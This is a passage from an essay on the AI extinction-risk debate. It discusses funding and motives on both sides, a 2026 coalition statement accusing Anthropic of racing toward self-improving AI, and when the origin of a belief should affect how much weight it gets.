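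Johnston heads The Midas Project, a group that campaigns for AI companies to behave responsibly, so he isn't neutral either. His data fit more than one explanation. Posts would have surged after such a widely read resignation whether or not anyone was coordinating them, and he found heavy posting by commentators with no known ties to the industry. He also concedes that safety groups are well funded. He makes a good case that the industry amplifies doubts about AI risk, but it didn't create all of them, since Pinker published his in 2018, years before Leading the Future existed.

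Money doesn't divide neatly between the camps either. Greg Brockman, who co-wrote OpenAI's proposal for limits on AI, is also the biggest donor to Leading the Future.

### Unlikely allies against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a short attack on the company. Its signatories included Pinker, Verdon and Soares, who hold very different views on the risk of extinction from AI. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

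They all accused Anthropic of racing its rivals to build self-improving AI, even though it warns that such systems could slip out of people's control or leave a few with too much power. They also accused it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. In their view, this is a "reckless attempt to amass power" that people should refuse to accept.

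Signatories didn't have to agree that AI might escape control, because the text attributes that warning to Anthropic. It also doesn't mention extinction, give a probability or propose a law. Soares can read it as a protest against a race that he expects to kill everyone. Verdon, who thinks alarm about AI helps a few companies centralise power, can read it as a protest against that centralisation. Pinker can sign it and still think the apocalyptic scenarios are far-fetched.

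Torres also signed the same list as Verdon and Soares, with the description "Anti-TESCREAL Activist". This fits poorly with any theory that treats the arguments about AI as a contest between two teams. It doesn't refute the TESCREAL thesis, since people can join their opponents against a company they all distrust. These signatories share a suspicion of concentrated power, which people can have whatever they think about extinction.

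The coalition could be this broad because signing committed nobody to a policy. Verdon presumably would not have signed a demand to halt superintelligence, nor Soares a demand to release every model openly. The signatures are also weak evidence that the charges are true. Anthropic did drop its commitments to pause, but whether its lobbying was self-serving depends on what it asked for and why. Amodei maintains that staying at the frontier lets the company raise safety standards elsewhere.

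### When a belief's origin matters

People have most reason to ask where a belief came from when they have to take it on trust. Anyone can check Charles Jones's arithmetic about growth and extinction without knowing who employs him. But few people can judge for themselves whether alignment is hard, so they rely on specialists. Agreement among a hundred specialists is much better evidence if each studied the problem independently than if they all learned it from the same mentor. Agreement among a hundred investors is likewise weaker evidence if they would all lose money when governments regulated AI.

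Another reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought safety researchers had a stronger motive to hold their view than superforecasters had to hold theirs. If safety researchers are right, they may be among the most important people in history, while superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%. This argument has some merit, although superforecasters built their reputations partly on respecting precedent and might not like finding that they had been wrong to rely on it.

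A bias in someone's judgement is a reason to give that judgement less weight, but not evidence for the opposite view. Suppose a person thinks the risk is 2%, raises this to 10% after hearing that many researchers are worried, and then learns that the researchers all got the idea from one blog. The person should lower the estimate back towards 2%, not to zero.

Arguments and observations are easier to separate from the people who offer them. Andreessen's firm stands to profit if AI companies face few rules, which is a good reason to check his claim that AI has no more will of its own than a toaster. But checking it means studying what AI agents do without being told to, and the firm's investments don't affect the result.
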